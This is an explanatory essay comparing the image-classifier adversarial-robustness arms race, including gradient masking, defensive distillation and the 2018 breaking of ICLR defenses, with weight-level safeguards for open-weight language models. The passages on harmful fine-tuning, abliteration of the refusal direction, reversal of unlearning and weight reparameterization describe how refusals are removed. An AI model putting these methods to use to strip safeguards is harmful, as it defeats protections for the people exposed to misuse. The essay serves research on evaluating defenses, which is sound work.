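# Will weight-level defenses against white-box jailbreaks repeat the adversarial robustness arms race?

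## White-box attacks and how a defense can hide the gradient

In a white-box attack on a machine-learning model, the attacker can see the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values it computes between input and output) and its gradients (how much the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly). Researchers first studied white-box attacks on image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can make the classifier mislabel a photograph with near-total confidence. Researchers proposed many defenses, but between 2016 and 2020 most of the published ones failed as soon as someone wrote an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed around full knowledge of the particular defense.

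Language models have brought the problem back in another form. Several companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, so every user has white-box access. A developer who wants such a model to keep withholding dangerous help has to train or edit the safeguard into the parameters. These weight-level defenses are recent, and whether they will fare better than the image defenses did is an open question. Much depends on whether a defense removes the unwanted behavior or only spoils the signal that attackers use to reach it. The difference is easiest to see in an image classifier.

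### Searching for a small change that does damage

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that lies close to an ordinary input, by some measure of distance, and that the classifier nonetheless gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search for one as an optimization problem. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that is high when a model with weights $\theta$ does badly on input $x$, whose correct label is $y$. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by changing the input:

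$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all those that alter no pixel by more than a small amount. For small photographs, a common limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 levels out of 256. The set $S$ is part of the threat model, a statement of the attacker's knowledge, permitted actions and resources. The word "robust" means little without a threat model, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture always succeeds.

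The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) counts a model as safe only when $S$ contains no adversarial input. This is hard to establish by trying attacks, because a failed attack gives no bound on the size of the smallest change that fools the model. A successful attack gives an upper bound, but a security guarantee needs a lower bound, as Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*.

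Nobody can check every point in $S$. A color image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 separate values, and the attacker may shift all of them at once. So attackers climb. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which despite its name goes uphill on the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the current image $x^t$, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would make the model do worse. The attacker then changes every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the resulting image is outside the permitted set, the projection $\Pi$ replaces it with the nearest permitted image. The attacker repeats the process from the new image.

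This kind of climb can stop at a local maximum of the loss even when a much higher one is nearby. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. For each image, the end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that projected gradient descent does about as well as any attack that relies on gradients alone. But the conjecture is based on networks whose loss an attacker can increase by following the gradient, and a defense can change the loss surface.

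### Masking, with a one-number example

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for defenses that leave a model without useful gradients. In Goodfellow's account, the gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed the wrong way. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines masking geometrically, as a local gradient that does not line up usefully with the direction of the nearest adversarial example. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when a defense's design necessarily makes the gradients missing, wrong, random, vanishing or exploding. More broadly, masking is any effect that hides or spoils the signal an attack uses while leaving the unwanted behavior reachable.

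A classifier with a single number $x$ as its input can show the effect. Suppose its score is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(100x)$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and it answers "yes" when the score is above one half. At $x = 0.5$, the score is 1 to more than twenty decimal places, and its slope is about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. An attacker who wants a "no" and lowers $x$ by the slope at each step would need roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ steps.

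Projected gradient descent still fails here in practice, even though it uses only the sign of the gradient. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the score to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the slope returns exactly 0, and the sign of zero is zero. The search never leaves its starting point, and a tester who looked no further would record a perfectly robust classifier. Yet moving $x$ by 0.6, to $-0.1$, lowers the score to 0.00005 and flips the answer.

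The plain version, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, gives the same answer as the steep version for every input, because both switch answers at zero. Multiplying by 100 therefore corrects no errors and doesn't move the boundary. But the plain version's slope at $x = 0.5$ is 0.24, which is large enough for gradient search to cross the boundary easily.

An attacker who suspects masking here can ignore the sigmoid and follow $100x$, which has a slope of 100 everywhere, or try a few points at random. The attacker can also run the search on the plain version and try the result on the masked one. Papernot and colleagues used this last approach on real networks. They trained a substitute model on the target's output labels, found adversarial examples for the substitute, and tried those on the target.

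Their results show masking in one network and what looks like real robustness in another. Both networks had adversarial training, meaning their training data included adversarial examples. When those examples used changes of at most 0.15, a direct attack with changes of 0.3 succeeded 10% of the time, while examples made on the substitute succeeded 39% of the time. Someone with the weights can do everything that someone without them can, so the direct attack should have succeeded at least as often, but its search had stalled. When the training examples used changes of 0.3, the gap nearly disappeared, with the direct attack succeeding 0.9% of the time and the substitute's examples 1.3%.

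A developer can mask gradients without meaning to. Goodfellow gives the example of a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely changes a picture, but its slope is zero almost everywhere. Units in an ordinary network can also saturate like the steep sigmoid through numerical accident, and the tester gets no warning.

### Why the safeguard has to travel with the weights

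A company that serves a language model from its own computers can screen prompts and replies with separate classifiers, watch accounts for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how releasing the weights undermines these protections. A user who runs the model at home can leave out any filter shipped alongside it, and no central party sees the prompts. Copies also stay in circulation whatever the developer later decides. OpenAI rolled back an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but it had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

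OpenAI acknowledged this at release in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern for similar reasons, and adds that their built-in safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

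That leaves defenses in the weights themselves, and expectations for those are also modest. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing it laborious. Developers' goal is usually called tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key gap in the evidence is how much tamper resistance current methods provide against real attackers.

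### The three things an attacker can change

Someone attacking an image classifier changes the picture, but someone who has downloaded a language model can change the input, fine-tune the weights, or edit them directly.

Attacks that change the input include ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They also include prompts optimized using the model's gradients. These optimized prompts are the closest equivalent of adversarial images.

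Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released model to make it comply with harmful requests or regain knowledge that its developer removed. It also uses gradients, this time with respect to the weights $\theta$, to minimize a loss that falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely.

Direct editing changes the weights without training. In many models, refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the internal activations, called the refusal direction, which largely separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. Abliteration, the best-known form of direct editing, suppresses that direction in the weights. It uses averages of activations and some linear algebra but no gradients, so a defense that works purely by flattening or scrambling gradients does not stop it.

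Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, sort attacks a little differently, into changes to inputs, to activations and to weights. The last two categories overlap for open-weight models, because an attacker can often write a change to the activations permanently into the weights. Their experiments show that a model can resist attacks of one kind and still be vulnerable to another. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They then measured the remaining knowledge with the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. The original model scored 0.70, and unlearning with a method called PB&J lowered the score to 0.31. The best of five input attacks raised it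 only to 0.32, while the best of six attacks on activations and weights raised it to 0.64.

### Refusing and not knowing

A model that gives no help with a dangerous request may be refusing despite having the relevant knowledge, or it may lack that knowledge. The two cases can look alike from outside, but an attacker who only has to overcome a refusal has much less work than one who has to find the missing material, train the model on it and check whether the model learned it.

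OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data for gpt-oss and trained the models to refuse harmful requests. It then fine-tuned the larger model on biology and on cybersecurity, as an attacker might. Its safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned versions stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, argue that harmful fine-tuning often just removes a refusal, because the model already learned the harmful knowledge in pretraining. They tested two fine-tuning defenses, TAR and SEAM, with attacks that use no gradients. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a Llama model protected by SEAM went from answering none to answering 96%. The same model without the defense reached 97%, so SEAM had made one route to the knowledge harder without removing the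 knowledge. TAR held up better, at 62%. These figures count a request as answered if any one of many attack variants succeeded, so they somewhat overstate the attacks' success, with or without a defense.

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model, but a low test score can't confirm that the knowledge is gone. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the unlearning method ELM lowered a model's WMDP biology score to 0.24, about what guessing would give, and the strongest tampering attack raised it back to 0.71, level with the original model. They report that fine-tuning can undo the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. That is hardly enough to teach a model the subject from scratch, so most of the knowledge had presumably stayed in the weights.

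### Far away, or hard to reach by one kind of search

For a weight-level defense, then, the question is whether the harmful version of the model is far from the released one or only hard to reach by one kind of search. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, offer a way to make this exact for fine-tuning. For a given attack $A$ on released weights $\theta$, let $\tau(\theta; A)$ be the number of updates the attack needs before the loss on a harmful dataset falls to a chosen threshold. What a defender wants to know is the smallest such number over the whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks available:

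$$\tau_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau(\theta; A)$$

Testing a defense with one attack gives one value of $\tau(\theta; A)$, and the minimum over attacks may be far lower. When it is, the defense has hidden the gradient in weight space, as the factor of 100 did with the sigmoid.

The gap can exist even between two models that behave identically. If a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, only their product affects the output, so the settings $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ give the same output for every input. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second. Fine-tuning would change the second model's behavior about fifty times faster per step, and an attacker who receives the first model can convert it into the second before fine-tuning.

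Large language models have symmetries of this kind. Rosati and colleagues used one to rewrite the weights of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in an equivalent form. The model's developers had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data. After a fixed amount of fine-tuning, the original filtered model answered 58.5% of the attack's own training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for a matching unfiltered model and 69.3% for the rewritten one. They conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance was an artifact of how its weights were written. On questions held back from the fine-tuning, the rewritten model still scored lower than the unfiltered one, at 54% against 60%. With three runs per condition, that difference could be noise, but some of the resistance could also be real.

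*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), an earlier paper from Rosati's group, uses the same freedom for defense. Its method rewrites the weights so that the outputs stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning updates become numerically ineffective. This does not move the model any further from the harmful behavior, and the paper proves that an attacker can undo a broad class of such defenses with resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model.

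Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, found that the straight-line distance a defense moves the weights is a poor guide to how well it holds up. In one comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model, an unlearning method called selective pruning moved the weights more than a hundred times as far as a method called NPO did. Yet after further fine-tuning, the pruned model regained about twice as much of the forgotten text as the NPO model. Which weights had moved predicted the outcome much better than how far they had moved.

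"Far" has to mean hard to reach even by the easiest route, and a tester can only approximate that by trying many routes. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and tuned each attack's settings to each model. The defenses that developers had added during safety training largely failed. Image researchers had the set $S$ to limit how far an attacker could go, but there is no agreed limit for changes to weights.

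## The nine image-classifier defenses of 2018

Because researchers had agreed on which changes an attacker could make to an image, one successful attack was enough to refute a defense. In 2018, Athalye and two colleagues broke most of the white-box defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. The two colleagues had already broken defensive distillation, a defense that looked almost perfect when it came out in 2015 but turned out to have hidden the gradient that attacks relied on.

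### Defensive distillation

The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. If $z_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$, the probability of that class is

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature evens the probabilities out, and a low one gives nearly everything to the class with the largest logit.

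In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues adapted a method for compressing a large network into a small one. They trained two networks of the same size. The first learned from ordinary labels at a high temperature, up to 100. They then trained the second at the same temperature, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. For example, the label for a badly written 7 might include a 40% chance of its being a 1. After training, they set the second network's temperature back to 1 for use.

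The defense cut the success rate of an attack that could alter at most 112 pixels of a picture. The rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. The defense also shrank the network's gradients. Their average size was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 8 for the ordinary network.

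Papernot and colleagues took the small gradients as a sign that the network had become smoother. They argued that the gradient of $F_i$ contains a factor of $1/T$, so for given logits a high temperature makes the output less sensitive to the image. Resetting the temperature to 1 does not change the weights, so they expected the low sensitivity to persist, though they said this needed further formal analysis.

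But when the softmax divides the logits by 100 during training, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the temperature is 1 and the division no longer shrinks them. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the logits' absolute values added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. With logits that large, one probability is practically 1, the others are practically 0, and the gradient usually rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The steep sigmoid has the same problem, except that here the factor of 100 comes from the temperature.

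The remedy was to divide the logits by $T$ before computing the gradient. With that and two smaller changes, the old attack succeeded on 96.4% of pictures against the distilled digit network and 86% against an ordinary one. Carlini and Wagner note that they had adapted the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair.

Within weeks, a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change to a picture. All three succeeded on every picture tested. Carlini and Wagner also trained digit classifiers at temperatures from 1 to 100. The older attack failed more often as the temperature rose, as the original paper had reported. With the new attack, the average distance to an adversarial example had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature, so raising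 the temperature had weakened the older attack without making the network harder to fool.

Distillation may have slightly increased the change the attack had to make to a picture. On CIFAR-10 the average change, measured as a straight-line distance, was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. On digits the figures were 2.2 and 1.76. This was far less protection than the near-immunity originally reported. An attacker also did not need the distilled network's gradients, because adversarial pictures that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence fooled the distilled one too.

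The defense's designers did not concede at once. Later in July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that it also stopped the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes a single step along the sign of the gradient. The attack's success rate on digits fell from 88.03% to under 1.5%. The report did not mention the new attack. Dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the single-step method work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. By the next year, Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the defense, and wrote that it destroyed the gradients "instead of reducing the model's error". They proposed a revised version and called its evaluation preliminary. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later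 reported that simpler attacks that predated Carlini and Wagner's could also evade the original defense.

Distillation is probably the image defense closest to what developers of open-weight language models are attempting. Its protection was entirely in the trained weights, with no added filter or randomness.

### Nine defenses at one conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted thirteen papers on defenses for 2018. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while the other two defenses held up. In some versions of the paper, the count is seven of eight, because one of the two defenses that held up is left out. The paper won a best paper award at the ICML conference that year.

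The designers of these defenses took evaluation seriously. Multi-step gradient attacks were already a standard test, and most of the papers devoted about half their space to evaluation. But a gradient attack is a poor test of a defense that interferes with gradients, and Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happened. Gradients are *shattered* when they are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes an operation with no usable slope. They are *stochastic* when the defense makes random choices, so each run gives a different gradient. They *vanish or explode* when a defense runs so many steps in a row that the product of their slopes becomes too small or too large to use.

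| Defense | Gradients | Images | Accuracy under designers' attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | Attack never succeeded | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | Single-step attack only | 0% |
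| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 70% to over 95%, by model | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Usable | CIFAR-10 | 16% | Not lowered |

Accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The rows are hard to compare because ImageNet photographs are much harder to classify than handwritten digits, and the changes an attacker may make to a picture differ between rows. Several of the papers also proposed adding adversarial training to the defense, and for those the table shows accuracy without it.

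### Approximating the backward pass

To find a gradient, software runs a picture forward through the network, then works backward from the output, multiplying the layers' slopes together. If any layer's slope is zero, the whole product is zero.

Thermometer encoding has such a layer. It replaces the brightness $x$ of each pixel with a row of $l$ binary digits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

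With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Brightening the pixel to 0.69 gives the same digits, so the slope is zero. The designers wanted to disrupt the nearly linear behavior that, on one theory, makes networks vulnerable. *Thermometer Encoding* reports a significant increase in robustness. The designers knew that ordinary gradient search could not handle binary digits, so they wrote an attack that could, and it left accuracy at 50%.

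Athalye and colleagues sent the picture forward through the real encoding and, on the way back, used the slope of a smoother function that resembles it:

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1)$$

For a brightness of 0.66, this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then zeros. The six positive numbers rise as the pixel gets brighter, so the search has a gradient to follow. The technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but over many steps the search still reduced accuracy to 0%, no better than a network without the encoding.

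Many defenses put a filter $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$ to clean up the picture. Because the filter returns something close to what it received, $g(x) \approx x$, an attacker can treat its slope as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

This approximation was enough to defeat JPEG compression, one of the five input transformations in the table. The forward pass still has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

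Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack cut that to 30%, while adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. This was probably because the training examples came from the designers' own weak attack, and the network had learned to resist only that attack.

Their results already contained a hint of this. Adversarial images made on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack had lowered it only to 80%. One of the designers, Ian Goodfellow, had co-written the paper that introduced the term "gradient masking", so knowing about the problem was evidently not enough to avoid it.

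### Averaging over the randomness

The random defense by Cihang Xie and colleagues enlarges a picture 299 pixels wide to a random size of at most 330 pixels and places it at random in a frame of 331 by 331. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. A gradient computed for one combination applies only to that combination, so a change to the picture that fools the classifier on one run may fail on the next.

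The designers' strongest attack looked for a change that worked on a small, fixed set of combinations, and it left accuracy at 32.8%. They wrote that attacking over many more would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. It turned out that an attacker doesn't have to go through them all. The goal is a change that works on average over the distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of random transformations $t$, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

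$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

A few fresh random draws at each step give a rough estimate of the right-hand side, and the errors tend to cancel as the search goes on. This technique is called expectation over transformation. It reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. They thought the earlier attack had overfitted to its fixed set of combinations.

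Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network, failed in much the same way. Its designers had tested it with a single step along a single random gradient. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by averaging over multiple gradients and fixing a numerical problem caused by dividing by numbers close to zero.

### Changing variables

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both use a generative model trained on normal pictures to try to repair an input before classifying it. Defense-GAN's generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture. The defense searches for the $z$ that makes $G(z)$ closest to the input, then classifies $G(z)$ instead of the input.

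The search takes many steps, and an attacker who wants the exact gradient has to work back through every one. Over a thousand steps, the gradient would shrink to about $10^{-46}$ of its size if each step multiplied it by 0.9, and grow by a factor of about $10^{41}$ if each step multiplied it by 1.1.

To get around this, the attacker can look only at pictures that the repair step $g$ would leave alone. Suppose there is a differentiable function $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. If the attacker writes the picture as $x = h(z)$ and searches over $z$, then $f(g(h(z)))$ is just $f(h(z))$, and the repair step drops out of the calculation. For Defense-GAN, the generator itself can serve as $h$, and the attacker minimizes

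$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated picture close to the original $x$. The second is low when the classifier gets the picture wrong, and $c$ sets the balance between them.

This search found an adversarial picture every time, with an average change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defense. So the generator can produce pictures that look right but that the classifier mislabels, and even a perfect repair step would let them through.

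The real repair step is imperfect, though, and it moves those pictures to somewhere the classifier handles correctly. Changing variables had shown that the errors were still there, but it did not break a working defense by itself. Athalye and colleagues therefore approximated the backward pass, the technique they also used to break PixelDefend. This attack succeeded on 45% of pictures and left accuracy at 55%. It is unclear how much of that 55% is robustness and how much a better attack could remove. In the conference talk, they listed Defense-GAN among the challenges they left for others.

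### Objections and replies

Like Xie's group, two other teams had explained in advance why a stronger attack would not work. The PixelDefend team had dismissed an attack on the complete system because the gradients would vanish and the attack would take too much computation. The input-transformations team had credited its success partly to randomness that the attacker could not see in advance. The new attacks were a response to all of these arguments. The input-transformations team also told Athalye and colleagues that one of its methods, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean ones, may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the patching works. That may well be true, but it applies to a different threat model, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't keep such details secret.

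Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's distances to its neighbors are distributed, which seemed to distinguish adversarial pictures from normal ones. Ma and colleagues, who proposed this use, objected that they had never meant it as a defense, but they had also reported that an attack designed to evade it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues attributed that failure to the gradient search, because the slope depends on which neighbors are currently nearest, and those change as the picture changes. They made high-confidence adversarial pictures without taking the detector into account, and it passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of untouched pictures.

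In the talk, Athalye and colleagues also conceded that they had often broken the parts of a defense separately and had not usually tried each defense together with adversarial training. They replied that combining weak defenses seldom produces a strong one, unless there is reason to think the parts cover each other's weaknesses. When asked whether their attacks were correct, they said they had reproduced the original results, shown their own results to the defenses' designers, and made their code public, but could still be wrong. A coding mistake is less of a concern for the broken defenses, since anyone can feed an adversarial image to the classifier and check the answer. A better attack could still break the two defenses that survived.

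### Why adversarial training held up

Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, makes the attacker's search a part of training:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the pictures that this search finds. For each batch, the method runs projected gradient descent to find pictures with high loss, then adjusts the weights to classify them correctly.

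Danskin's theorem supports the procedure. If the search finds the true worst case and the loss is smooth, adjusting the weights for that case lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, but the loss on adversarial pictures still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

The broken defenses made the classifier's mistakes harder for an attacker to find, whereas adversarial training tries to correct them. In terms of the sigmoid, it moves the point where the answer flips, which doesn't require making the curve steeper.

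Adversarial training can still produce gradient masking if the training attack is weak. A network can lower its training loss either by classifying the worst-case inputs correctly or by causing the attack to find only easy ones. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks only on single-step attacks that were allowed to change the image by a large amount, the networks overfitted to those examples and had no robustness against projected gradient descent. An attack that starts at a random point and takes many steps is harder to thwart in this way.

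Their CIFAR-10 results look as expected if the gradient is informative. The network labeled 87.3% of ordinary pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under a short run of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under a longer run. Adversarial pictures made on an independently trained copy lowered accuracy less than direct attacks did, to no less than 64.2%. Athalye and colleagues' own attack left accuracy at 47%, so it did not improve on the designers' 45.8%.

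The other defense that survived, cascade adversarial training, is a variant with much weaker results. Its designers tested it with a strong attack from the start and claimed only 16% accuracy when images were changed by half the permitted amount, and that claim held up. The version by Mądry and colleagues keeps more than 70% accuracy under changes of the same size.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures by about eight points, from the 95.2% that an ordinary network of the same design achieved. Small networks trained against the strong attack sometimes learned nothing and gave every picture the same label. Athalye and colleagues add that the method had proved difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and that training against one measure of change to a picture gives only limited protection when change is measured in other ways. Mądry and colleagues called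 the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" because an attacker could fool the network on more than half of the pictures.

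## Image defenses after 2018: adaptive attacks, checklists and what survived

After 2018, people who built defenses and people who broke them tried to agree on how to test a defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) provided a checklist. Papernot, Goodfellow and Mądry, who had each helped design a defense described above, were among the nine people who wrote it. Testing improved over the next few years, but most new defenses still failed.

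### The 2019 checklist

The main requirement is an adaptive attack. Once a defense is finished, its designers should try as hard as they can to break it. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is not enough, because those settings are tuned to older defenses.

Even a well-designed attack can fail because it stopped too early, so Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps. The curve should rise and then level off. If it is still rising at the last step, a longer attack would do better, and the defense looks stronger than it is. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether the success rate goes up. Gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 usually level off within 1,000 steps, but they cite a case that needed a million. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

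A level curve doesn't prove robustness, though. Against the steep sigmoid, the search never moves, so its curve is level from the start. Several other items on the list therefore use cases where the tester already knows the right answer. An attacker who may shift every pixel by half the brightness range can turn any picture solid gray, so no classifier can beat random guessing at that limit. An attack should also succeed when the tester removes the defense, or fixes the random choices of a randomized defense. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure against the full defense isn't evidence of robustness.

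Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to follow the checklist mechanically. They thought some useless defenses would probably pass every item, and noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses known, did not pass them all. They also asked designers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye's group had spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as testing them.

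### Five warning signs

A shorter list already existed. In their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues had described five signs that a defense is obfuscating its gradients:

1. A single-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step attack.
2. An attack that cannot see the gradients succeeds more often than one that can.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
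4. Random sampling finds adversarial pictures that gradient search misses.
5. Raising the limit on the size of the change does not raise the success rate.

None of these signs should appear when gradient search is working, so any one of them is good evidence of a problem. Their absence is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, but designers came to rely on it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (Bender, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes comparing white-box with black-box attacks, the second sign, as the typical way to tell masking from real robustness.

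*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents parametric noise injection as a counterexample. This defense adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, and the network learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Under ordinary projected gradient descent with changes of up to 4/255, the network without noise had 50.94% accuracy and one with noise in its weights had 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than that of the network without noise. The same thing happened in all sixteen versions they tried, across two types of network and two limits on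 the change.

The noise had weakened both single-step and multi-step attacks. The single-step attack left the noisy network at 71.24% accuracy and the multi-step attack at 60.60%, so the multi-step attack was still stronger and the first warning sign did not appear. For the other four signs, Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' own report. They recommend adding averaged gradients to the list, but accept that it may still miss some cases.

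### Thirteen defenses, most of them already tested adaptively

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all defense papers used adaptive attacks by 2020, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To see whether the newer defenses were better, they picked thirteen from leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and broke all of them. Most ended up no more robust than an ordinary network. The teams behind twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and confirmed the results.

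Three of the thirteen papers had no real adaptive analysis. The analyses in the others generally fell short, often because the designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defenses.

One defense trained several networks to differ in their predictions, and its designers reported 48.4% accuracy under an attack that ran for ten steps. Larger steps cut accuracy to 26%, running 50 steps cut it to 20%, and running 250 cut it to 10%, where it leveled off. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps, which would have shown most of this decline.

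Another defense, mixup inference, blends each picture with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its designers tested it by running an ordinary attack several times and averaging the resulting pictures, but averaging the results of failed attacks doesn't make the attack much stronger. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending step in their search for adversarial pictures. Accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without blending.

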